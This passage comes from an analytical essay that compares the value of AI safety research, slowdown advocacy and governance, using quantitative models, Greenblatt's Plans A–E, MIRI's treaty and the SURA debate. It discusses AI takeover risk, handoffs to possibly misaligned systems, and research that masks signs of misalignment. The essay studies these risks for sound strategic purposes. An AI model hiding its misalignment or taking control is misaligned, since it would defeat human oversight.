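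The result also depends on how compute is assumed to be split at the start. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. If capability research uses more than 64% of a company's compute, it is the cheaper source of compute even when customers could use everything it frees. Some of Anthropic's 73% must be safety work and other internal use, but the figure still suggests that the 50% assumed in the main case is too low, which favors slowing down.

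### Early or late safety work

Gan recommends doing more of the safety work early, because early work reduces more of the later hazards and because compute becomes more valuable to customers as the models improve. The ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls by at least 10% a month as long as neither use reaches a limit.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a backup plan with the opposite timing. If governments fail to agree on a global pause, the companies that take alignment seriously would jointly hold back development until their lead over less careful rivals ran out. They would do this at the last possible moment, when they could do alignment research with systems on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one without a global pause.

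In Gan's model, late work is the better choice only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive during the takeoff, and possibly much more. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, which would favor late work. A company that expects such a burst should save some of its effort for the end, but only if it is confident that it will still be in the lead and in control of its systems then.

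### How much should society spend?

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, estimates how much people should be willing to give up, using the method governments use for road safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Most of that cost was lost economic activity, so it is more like the cost of slowing AI than spending on safety research.

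In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that even people who care nothing for future generations should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk, every year for ten years. When the inputs vary at random, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, though it is zero in a third of the simulations. Giving weight to a future population as large as the present one raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

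These percentages, from a January 2025 draft, are higher than their inputs justify. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but removing all of the avoidable risk (half a percentage point) is worth only $50,000. The equations appear to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

With the full cost included, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and a 10% risk still justifies the original 15.8% of GDP. Even a 1% risk justifies spending about 2.7% of GDP if a future population gets the same weight as people alive today. Very large spending is therefore still justified for anyone who accepts the 10% in MIRI's treaty proposal, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1% and counts only people alive today.

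Jones treats everything that lowers the risk as one kind of spending, so the model can help estimate how large the total effort should be, but not how to divide it between research and slowing down.

### Where should the next dollar go?

Donors and campaigners have to divide their effort between safety research and slowing AI down. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, and cousin_it, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, debated how to do this in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (LessWrong, November 2026). They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were willing to publish. Each persuaded the other on many points, and they report that their positions "converged a lot."

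cousin_it made the case for activism to slow the AI race. According to Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an AI-written summary of the exchange, one reason was that AI companies move faster than society can respond. Another was that outsiders can make a technology safer, as the campaigner Ralph Nader did for cars without ever working on car technology. Herd replied that broad arguments can't settle the matter because projects differ so much. The post includes simple mathematical models and links to a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates. It ends by recommending urgent work on both alignment and slowing down, and on better models for choosing between them.

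One claim in the exchange is that some alignment work does harm by hiding signs of misalignment. If researchers suppress a model's bad behavior without removing the cause, there will be fewer alarming incidents and less pressure to be careful. In the formula at the start of this section, such work raises *r* but lowers *t*. Research that speeds up safety progress by 20% does net harm if it shortens the remaining time by more than a sixth. For example, with *r* at 0.5 and two years left, a 50% risk would fall to 18%. If the research raised *r* to 0.6 but shortened the time by six months, the risk would fall only to 20%.

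The same test applies to safety research that also makes AI more capable and so brings the danger sooner. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by deciding how to split compute before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities.

Deliberately withholding useful alignment work is also risky, because researchers would have to let the warning signs appear and then fix the problem at the last minute. The post compares this to playing chicken with the headlights off. Its view of resignations is similarly mixed. Barlark reports a suggestion that fewer than 5% of the alignment staff at AI companies should quit in public protest, and that more capability researchers should. A few resignations could alert outsiders, but if every worried employee left, only the optimists would remain.

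Herd had argued in an earlier post that if alignment is very hard, humanity must halt AI development or probably die, and that if it is easier, people should mainly work on alignment. A commenter objected that someone with a high p(doom) might expect government involvement to make things worse, while someone with a low p(doom) might still want governments to end the race. A short delay is also worth little when *r* is low, so hard alignment is a reason to slow down only if the delay can last long enough for slow research to succeed or for people to find some other protection.

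### The assumed effect of research

Three of the models put a number on the effect of safety work, each in different units.

| Model | Assumed effect of safety work | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese | A year of work by the whole field removes 1 percentage point from a 50% risk | A guess that alignment would take about 50 years |
| Gan | Moving another 1% of a company's compute from customers to safety removes about 1.6 points when the risk is near 50% | A fit to the AI Futures Project's judgment about the effect of safety rules |
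| Jones | A full year's GDP removes a quarter of a point from a 1% risk | An assumption, which the simulations vary from no effect to almost complete removal of the avoidable risk |

None of these numbers is based on measurements of what past research achieved, and they imply very different effects per dollar. American GDP is about $29 trillion at $85,000 per person, so on Jones's assumption the first $100 million of spending would remove about a millionth of a percentage point of risk. If the alignment field spent $100 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, McAleese's guess implies that this money would remove a full point, about 800,000 times as much. Jones assumes that research could remove at most half a point of risk, while McAleese assumes 50, which explains a factor of 100. The remaining factor of about 8,000 comes from different assumptions about how effective research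 is per dollar.

Jones's curve probably understates the value of the first grants. It covers trillions of dollars of spending, and the best projects would have all the money they could use long before spending reached that level. The corrected result that optimal spending is zero at a 1% risk is therefore weak evidence against a research budget in the millions.

According to Barlark, Herd's top priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, which is now mostly guesswork. If they don't, research that works well on current models could leave *r* almost unchanged for superhuman systems, and funders would get much less safety for their money than they expected.

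## How do the chances of political success change the best plan?

Money spent on safety research at least buys some research. Money spent on governance may buy nothing, because a law or treaty lowers the risk only if governments adopt it. The expected value of governance work is

*p* × (*R*<sub>0</sub> − *R*<sub>1</sub>) − *q* × *h*,

where *p* is how much the work raises the chance of the policy, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the risk without the policy and *R*<sub>1</sub> is the risk with it. The last term covers attempts that backfire: *q* is the chance of that, and *h* is how much it would raise the risk.

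Suppose a campaign makes a treaty 2 percentage points more likely, and the treaty would cut the risk from 50% to 10%. The campaign would then reduce the expected risk by 0.8 points. If it also has a 10% chance of turning AI safety into a partisan issue, which would raise the risk by 3 points, that adds back 0.3 points, leaving a net reduction of 0.5.

A policy's chance of success is different from *p*. If a treaty is already 60% likely, a campaign that persuades no one doesn't make it more likely. *R*<sub>0</sub> is the risk from whatever would happen instead, which may be a weaker policy rather than no policy.

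### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much governments and companies are willing to do about misalignment.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for American developers | 1–3 years |
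| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute and little support | Little |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Plans C and D both prepare for a handoff, in which AI systems that seem trustworthy enough take over from people the work of making later systems safe. Under Plan C the handoff is quick and possibly "janky", while under Plan D the team first tries to get as much safety research as it can out of the AI systems.

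Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If the plans differed only in time, a fall from 75% to 7% over ten years would imply a rate of safety progress of about 0.24 in Section 5's formula. At that constant rate, six months of work would lower the risk only from 75% to 67%, so Plan C would be hardly better than Plan E. Anyone who thinks Plan C is much safer must believe that the first months reduce the risk far more than later ones, or that careful people reduce it in ways that don't take long.

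### What a percentage point is worth

Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the total risk by

0.01 × (75 − 7) = 0.68 points.

That is a large benefit, but it doesn't account for how much effort it takes to gain the point. Plan A needs at least two rival governments to change course, while a few managers could move a company from Plan D to Plan C. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and stresses the role of AI companies' leaders and staff.

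This table gives an example of how the numbers can lead to that conclusion. Only the 7% and the 75% are Greenblatt's, and the other numbers are invented.

| Plan | Chance of this plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.4 points |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| D | 40% | 50% | 20.0 points |
| E | 25% | 75% | 18.8 points |
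| Total | 100% | | 45.6 points |

Research that cut the risk under Plans C and D by a tenth would lower total risk by 2.5 percentage points. Campaigners would have to raise the chance of Plan A from 5% to 8.7%, and lower the chance of Plan E by the same amount, to get the same result. Cutting the risk under Plan A by a tenth would barely lower the total, because that plan is unlikely and already fairly safe.

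Moving a point from Plan D to Plan C is worth 0.25 points here, compared with 0.68 for moving one from Plan E to Plan A, so it is the better investment if it takes less than 37% of the resources. The 0.68 may overstate the value of the treaty campaign, because if governments are close to signing a global deal, the world would probably not end up in Plan E without the deal. A final push from Plan B to Plan A would gain only 0.08 points for each point moved.

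However, a campaign for Plan A can fail and still frighten a government into Plan B or a company into Plan C. If it moved one point from Plan E evenly to the other four plans, the gain would be 0.51 points, most of what a pure success would bring. Greenblatt also makes an exception for Plan E. Technical methods are of little use in a company where nobody intends to apply them, and he thinks the priority under that plan is to increase political will.

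Greenblatt's preference for Plans C and D depends on the handoff working, which Scher and colleagues doubt in their treaty proposal. Early human-level systems would have to be aligned, or do useful safety work despite being misaligned, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely. They also expect such systems to be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones to be more dangerous to use. Someone who agrees might put the risk at 70% under Plan C and 73% under Plan D. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C would then reduce overall risk by 0.03 points, while moving it from Plan D to Plan A would reduce risk by 0.66 points. The treaty would therefore be the better choice even if that shift took twenty times as much effort.

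### The deal in *AI 2040*

Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A. This is consistent with his earlier position, since the plan with the best outcome need not be the one where additional work helps most. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a supplement by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen that advises a responsible company on what to do under Plan C.

In Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments agree to hold back superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of." Even so, world output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize an interview with the co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. Development then pauses in the mid-2030s at top-expert-dominating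 AI, and the number of these AIs doubles once or twice a year.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance of happening. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* gives Plan A a 3–15% chance and Plan D, the most likely path, 25–50%. The first range for Plan A may be higher because "something like it" covers more cases.

A campaign's effect on the chance of a deal depends on how likely the deal already is. If a campaign raises the odds of a deal by a tenth, a 5% chance becomes about 5.5%, while a 20% chance becomes about 21.6%. The gain is over three times as large in the second case, so the paper's range of estimates for that chance leaves the value of a campaign very uncertain.

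Disagreement about Plan A's safety matters less. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, about twice Greenblatt's 7% for takeover. At 15%, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A still lowers risk by 0.60 points, instead of 0.68. But both figures could be too low for a real deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them.

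The plan letters in *AI 2040* only partly match Greenblatt's. In both, Plan A is an international slowdown and Plan C is a company using some of its lead for safety. In *AI 2040*, Plan B has the United States sabotaging Chinese AI projects, whereas Greenblatt defines it by the one to three years of safety work that the US government makes possible. Plan D is a race at full speed in *AI 2040* and a race with a small safety team in Greenblatt's version. Timewell lists no Plan E, so the 25–50% for Plan D probably covers some futures that Greenblatt would call Plan E. Timewell does list a Plan S, an indefinite halt, which Greenblatt's five plans don't include.

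### How Plan S differs

MIRI's proposed treaty, the most detailed version of Plan S, would halt AI development before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. That is much earlier than Plan A, which continues until AI outperforms top experts. Scher and colleagues argue for the earlier halt because nobody can reliably predict when a new model will become dangerous, and because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

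They would also ban research into better AI methods. The computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a model that had needed 10,000 chips would need about 41, and inspectors would struggle to find so few.

Plan A makes AI research public, though it also tries to slow the discovery of better methods. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open publication could lead someone to an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI would run on modest hardware. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly run it, and the deal would survive only if both were too afraid to run it.

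The two camps hold similar positions. The same author called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A." Another commenter proposed "Plan A*", which would let research continue but sharply restrict the supply of AI chips, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The author considered it competitive with the published plan.

Plan S may need more political will than Plan A, but its supporters think it needs less luck. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an earlier report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI that compares four broad strategies. According to the post, the report shows that a halt depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. But a plan with fewer conditions isn't necessarily more likely to work. A plan that needs one condition with a 10% chance of being met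 is less likely to work than a plan that needs four conditions, each with a 60% chance if the previous ones are met, because 0.6<sup>4</sup> is about 13%.

Partial success is also worth much less under Plan S. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another developer caught up. They think a halt may need to last decades, which only worldwide enforcement would make possible. They therefore propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept now.

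### Deals that collapse

A treaty can still fail after it is signed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a deal backed by the threat of destroying data centers. If the United States broke the deal and pulled ahead, it could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before China struck. The destruction would also leave China with a smaller share of the world's compute. China would therefore gain little by carrying out the threat, and the deal would hold only while both countries remained convinced that a fast takeoff was too dangerous. That conviction may not last, since presidents change and public support for a pause may fade.

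If a deal reached before the 2028 election had an 80% chance of surviving each American presidential election, its chance of surviving those of 2028, 2032 and 2036 would be 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51%. If the takeover risk is 7% when the deal lasts and 50% when it collapses, the average risk is 28%. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to an attempt at Plan A would then reduce the overall takeover risk by 0.47 percentage points, about a third less than Greenblatt's figures imply.

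The effects of a treaty's collapse depend on what people did while it held. Safety research from that period might leave the world better prepared when the race resumes, but if chips piled up while the treaty kept companies from using them, the race might also be faster than before. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders having to weigh the risk that a secret project is about to build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

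Politicians could also take over the AI companies, which none of the plans describes. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that the scenario leaves out this possibility, which politicians might choose if they thought the companies had become too powerful. A government that owned the leading companies could order a slowdown at home. It would also control their lead, and might be less willing to give it up in negotiations.

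Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, worries much less about policies that go too far. She considers the stakes of over-regulation tiny compared with those of under-regulation, and thinks poorly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget such a valuable technology. If she is right, the harm term in the formula is small for most laws. Her argument doesn't cover a policy that slows only the most careful developers, the case that divided AI safety advocates in late 2026.

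### Should a careful company stop alone?

In *Against SURA*, published in October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA believe that companies which take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. They also believe that employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that countries should restrict AI whatever their rivals do.

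Alexander still prefers a global pause. He groups all routes to one, including Plan S, under "Plan A", and calls everything else "Plan C", a much wider category than Greenblatt's. He argues that a global pause probably won't happen, so humanity's chances of survival depend largely on Plan C. The last-minute joint pause described in Section 7 is part of Plan C. It works only if companies that care about alignment are in the lead, and they would lose that lead if they stopped now. He also thinks stopping would make a global pause less likely.

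The illustrative table supports part of this. It gives a 54.4% total chance of avoiding takeover. Plan A supplies only 4.7 points of that, so more than nine-tenths comes from futures without a global pause. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he doubts that it settles what any individual or group should do. Even if most of humanity's hope lies in Plan C, one more campaigner could still do the most good by working toward Plan A.

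Whether a careful company should stop depends on how likely a global pause is, how much safer the world is with that company in front, and how far its stopping would change the chance of a pause. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause if it keeps going and *p*′ the chance if it stops. Stopping lowers the risk if

(*p*′ − *p*) × (*R*<sub>lead</sub> − *R*<sub>pause</sub>) > (1 − *p*′) × (*R*<sub>stop</sub> − *R*<sub>lead</sub>).

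*R*<sub>pause</sub> is the risk with a global pause. The other two are the risks without a pause, first if the careful company has kept its lead and then if it has stopped. The left side is the benefit of making a deal more likely, and the right side is the harm if the company gives up its lead and no deal follows. The table uses invented inputs, including a 7% risk under a pause and a 10% chance of a pause if the company keeps going.

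| Risk without a pause if the careful company leads | Risk without a pause if it has stopped | Chance of a pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 75% | 43% |
| 95% | 96% | 11% |

In the third row, stopping is the better plan only if it makes a global pause more than four times as likely. In the last row, the careful company is almost as dangerous as its rivals, so raising the chance of a pause by one percentage point is enough. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race can therefore favor stopping even if they expect it to have very little political effect.

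### What the lead is worth

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Nicholas Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander. He argues that a company with a lead and some market power can afford expensive precautions, such as extra monitoring or delays when a situation looks risky. If the leaders paused now, he says, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would adopt riskier strategies. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he would save the lead for later. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

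His timing is much more relaxed than that of Paul Christiano, who warned that a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months (Section 6). A company that saves its lead must also know when to use it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the ability to track and forecast risk as a separate requirement from the ability to hold AI back. A company with plenty of restraint but poor forecasts could keep waiting after the right time to use its lead had passed.

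In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks the assumption that the careful company's lead is good for the world. He thinks Plan C is equivalent to openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. In both, a group that considers itself good builds a dangerous technology quickly so that worse people don't build it first. Buterin appeals to a principle from Alexander's own earlier writing, that people should prefer methods that would still work well if everyone used them. If every company that considers itself the most responsible tries to stay ahead, they will all end up racing each other.

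Alexander replied that he wants a mutual pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second, and he accepted that the second might fail. But he said he had never suggested that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

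Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too.

These analogies differ on what happens if the better side wins. A coup is a catastrophe even if the plotters mean well, but a Ukrainian victory is not itself one. In the formula's terms, Alexander assumes that the risk is much lower when a careful company leads, while Pace's examples suggest that even a careful company's project is itself a threat. Pace's comparison fits better if nobody knows how to align superintelligence, since good intentions wouldn't make it safe. If alignment is difficult but possible with several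 months of care, Alexander's fits better.

### Would anyone follow?

Mowshowitz expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C as well as Plan A, though he isn't certain they would help rather than hurt. He thinks that employees clearly raise awareness when they resign and explain why, and that faster progress at a careful company uses up time that everyone needs. Decker fears that treating work at an AI company as indecent would make the companies dismiss their critics' warnings as a ploy.

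*Against SURA* treats stopping as permanent, while Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a temporary pause. A leading company would announce that it had stopped training more capable models, and perhaps all capabilities research. It would move the staff to alignment and product work, invite others to join the pause, and resume the stopped work if they didn't. Because the pause would cover only its own teams, the company could define it much more easily than governments could define a global one.

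This reduces the loss if nobody follows. A two-month pause would use up about a fifth to all of the 2-to-9-month lead that Greenblatt assumes for Plan C. If that raised the risk only from 50% to 52%, as in the first row of the table, increasing the chance of a global deal from 10% to 14% would make the pause worthwhile.

Alexander thinks it is easier for companies to promise to pause if others do than to pause alone. Geoffrey Irving disagrees, because a company that makes this promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. Irving's own proposal requires a similar judgment when the company decides whether enough others have followed.

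Nobody has good evidence of how a pause would affect the chances of a deal. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is a poor test because the company hasn't made resuming depend on what its rivals do. A short conditional pause would provide better evidence, since its organizers could see whether other companies or governments responded while they still had part of their lead.

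## Which assumptions reverse the ranking of research, slowdown and governance?

None of the models described so far compares safety research, slowdown and governance on the same scale. A small invented model can, and it is simple enough to show which assumptions decide the ranking.

### Three grants

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is

risk = e<sup>−*rT*</sup> × (1 − *g*).

As in Section 5, *r* is the rate of safety progress. *T* is the number of years until somebody tries to launch a superintelligent system, and e<sup>−*rT*</sup> is the chance that the system is unsafe, so a launch today would certainly be unsafe. *g* is the chance that a law or an outside evaluator blocks an unsafe launch. The model assumes that such a block ends the danger for good.

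A funder can afford one of three equally costly grants:

- research that raises *r* by 5%, for example from 0.2 to 0.21
- advocacy that adds a 1% chance of a ten-year halt, during which safety research continues
- governance work that raises *g* by one percentage point

If *r* is 0.2, *T* is 3 and *g* is 20%, the risk is 0.55 × 0.8, or 44%. The research grant lowers it by 1.3 points, to 42.6%. A halt would leave 13 years for safety work instead of three and cut the risk by 38 points, to 6%, but a 1% chance of a halt lowers the expected risk by only 0.4 points. The governance grant lowers the risk by one hundredth of 55%, or 0.5 points.

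| Assumptions | Total risk | Research removes | Advocacy removes | Governance removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.2, 1% chance of a halt | 44% | 1.3 points | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| *r* = 0.02, 1% chance of a halt | 75% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| *r* = 0.2, 5% chance of a halt | 44% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

When safety progress is ten times slower, governance ranks first. Adding 5% to such a low rate achieves very little, while blocking launches becomes more useful because more of them are unsafe. With *r* back at 0.2, advocacy ranks first if the same money buys a 5% chance of a halt instead of 1%. The first and third rows make the same assumptions about AI and differ only in the assumed effect of a dollar spent on advocacy.

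The total risk doesn't determine the ranking. In the first row, research removes about 3% of the total risk, governance 1.25% and advocacy 0.9%. If a launch today had a 10% chance of being unsafe, all three gains would be a tenth as large and their order would stay the same. Two funders with p(doom)s of 44% and 4.4% could therefore agree on the best grant. Funders who share a p(doom) of 44% could still disagree, because an *r* of 0.02 and a *g* of 53% give the same total, but governance then removes 0.9 percentage points and research 0.1.

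A halt does little to reduce risk if nothing improves while it lasts. At *r* = 0.02, ten extra years only lower the risk from 75% to 62%. Delay can also do harm if dangerous systems are already in use, as Section 7 explained. But things other than alignment research could improve during a halt. If governments used it to raise *g* from 20% to 60%, the risk would fall to 31% even with *r* at 0.02. A 5% chance of such a halt lowers the expected risk by 2.2 percentage points, more than twice as much as the governance grant does. Changing *r*, *T* or *g* in the original formula would not have produced this result, because the formula doesn't link a halt to *g*.

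### Less time and failed halts

The next table varies *T*, with *r* at 0.2, *g* at 20% and a 5% chance of a halt.

| Years left (*T*) | Total risk | Research removes | Advocacy removes | Governance removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.7 points | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

As in Section 7, research does better relative to slowdown advocacy when more time is left. Here advocacy leads until *T* reaches about 4.4 years, and research leads after that.

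If advocacy has only a 1% chance of causing a halt, it can't rank first at any value of *T*, because it would remove at most 1% of the risk in expectation, while the governance grant removes 1.25%. Governance then ranks first if fewer than about 15 months remain, and research ranks first otherwise.

A halt can also backfire. If it collapses almost immediately and the rush that follows leaves one year before launch instead of three, the risk rises from 44% to 65%, or by about 22 points. A successful halt lowers it by 38 points. If advocacy creates a 5% chance of a halt, it reduces risk less than research does once more than a fifth of halts would collapse this way, and less than governance does once more than 45% would. Above 64%, advocacy increases risk overall. Someone could therefore expect most halts to succeed and still prefer to fund research.

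### Changing inputs separately or together

Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for the uncertainty in a model's result. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the result is. The usual method changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. It is easy to interpret because any change in the result must come from the input that was changed.

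Varying one input at a time can also miss a reversal. In the first row of the first table, research leads. Halving either *r* (the speed of safety progress) or *T* (the time available) leaves research ahead of governance, by 0.9 points to 0.7, but halving both puts governance ahead, by 0.9 to 0.5.

Testing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as a model gains inputs. Saltelli and colleagues illustrate this with three inputs, whose possible values form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the center reaches the faces but never the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the points tested lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that some modelers avoid varying inputs together because doing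 so may produce an inconveniently wide range of results.

The spending estimates by Jones show how much the method matters. The best amount was zero in a third of the simulations that varied the inputs together, but it never fell below 5% of GDP when he changed one input at a time. Part of the difference comes from the simulations' wider ranges, which include cases where spending achieves almost nothing, and part comes from several unfavorable values occurring at once. (The cost error described in Section 7 affects both sets of results.)

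The three grants can be compared under every combination of four assumptions: *r* of 0.02, 0.2 or 1, *T* of 1, 3 or 10 years, *g* of 20% or 60%, and a 1% or 5% chance of a halt. Research leads in 16 of the 36 combinations, governance in 14 and advocacy in 6. Governance leads in all 12 combinations with the lowest *r* and in none with the highest, so *r* matters most to a funder considering governance. The counts aren't probabilities, because some combinations are more plausible than others.

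Some combinations are also more likely than others because the inputs are linked. In Section 6's slow takeoff, for example, *T* would be higher but *r* might be lower.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) preserve some of these links between inputs. They work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and tested their method on AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each trial of their simulation takes all its inputs from one expert, so a pessimist's answers stay together, whereas Froolow's survey simulation mixed answers from different experts. Murray and colleagues suggest identifying the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk estimate, and the disagreement among experts that matters most. They acknowledge that their model omits other links, such as the probable increase in attackers when attacks succeed more often.

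The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), measures how much learning the value of one factor would change the distribution of total risk. It covers nine attack scenarios and four factors: the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. All four contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so better data on only one would leave most of it unresolved.

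### Break-even values

A break-even value, which the British government calls a switching value, is the point at which an input would change the decision. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented public project with a £2 million initial investment and a net benefit of £582,000. The investment could rise by 29%, to £2.582 million, before the project stopped being worthwhile. A 40% rise in equipment costs would still leave a net benefit of £432,000, so the investment estimate is the more important one to check.

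The next table gives break-even values for the first row of the first table.

| Assumption | Value used | Research stops leading when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of safety progress (*r*) | 0.2 | below 0.084 (governance leads) |
| Years left (*T*) | 3 | below 1.3 (governance leads) |
| Chance of blocking an unsafe launch (*g*) | 20% | above 66% (governance leads) |
| How much the research grant raises *r* | 5% | below 2.1% (governance leads) |
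| Chance of a halt that the advocacy grant buys | 1% | above 3.4% (advocacy leads) |

People who disagree about a number may still agree about which side of the break-even value it lies on. If one adviser puts *r* at 0.15 and another puts it at 1, a funder choosing between these grants can ignore the disagreement. The last two rows are more troubling because nobody can reliably tell whether a grant makes a ten-year halt 1% or 4% more likely, and that difference decides whether to fund advocacy or research. A factor of 3.4 is enough to reverse the ranking here, while published assumptions about the effect of a dollar differ by a factor of about 800,000 (Section 7).

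Each break-even value is also correct only if the other inputs are. If only 18 months remain, the break-even value for *r* doubles to 0.17, and an adviser who estimated *r* at 0.15 would switch to favoring governance.

### What is worth finding out

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker would do, on average, by learning something before choosing. Analysts often express it in money, but they can use any measure of success. *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, for example, uses species' chances of survival. For the three grants, the natural unit is percentage points of risk.

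Suppose the funder thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.02, and advocacy buys a 1% chance of a halt.

| Choice | Gain if *r* = 0.2 | Gain if *r* = 0.02 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fund research | 1.30 points | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Always fund governance | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Learn *r*, then fund the better one | 1.30 | 0.94 | 1.12 |

Without more information, research and governance are almost tied. Learning *r* before choosing a grant would raise the average gain by 0.36 points, nearly half of what the best grant achieves without that knowledge. If ten grants do ten times as much good as one, a funder with money for ten should be willing to give up as many as three to learn *r*. A study that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would still raise the average gain by 0.21 points.

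The input that changes the total risk most isn't always the most valuable one to learn. If *r* is fixed at 0.2 and *T* is equally likely to be one year or ten, the total risk is 65% at one year and 11% at ten, a much wider gap than the 44% to 75% range that comes from uncertainty about *r*. But learning *T* is worth only 0.08 points, because research is much better than governance if ten years remain and only slightly worse if one year does. If advocacy gave a 10% chance of a halt, it would rank first at either value of *r*, so learning *r* would be worth nothing to this funder.

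An input is worth learning when people are unsure of its value, the result depends on it, and the choice between options is close, according to Glynn, Griffin and colleagues (2024) in *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*. In their example, a model of two breast cancer treatments, only two of the 21 uncertain inputs had any value when learned alone. One was worth 0.36 years of healthy life across British patients, and the other 0.19. Learning both was worth 2.41 years, over four times their sum and 71.5% of the value of resolving every uncertainty. One treatment was very likely to be better, and learning a single input would rarely have changed which one looked better. A funder who values research questions one by one can therefore reject several that would be worth answering together.

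### Facts and value judgments

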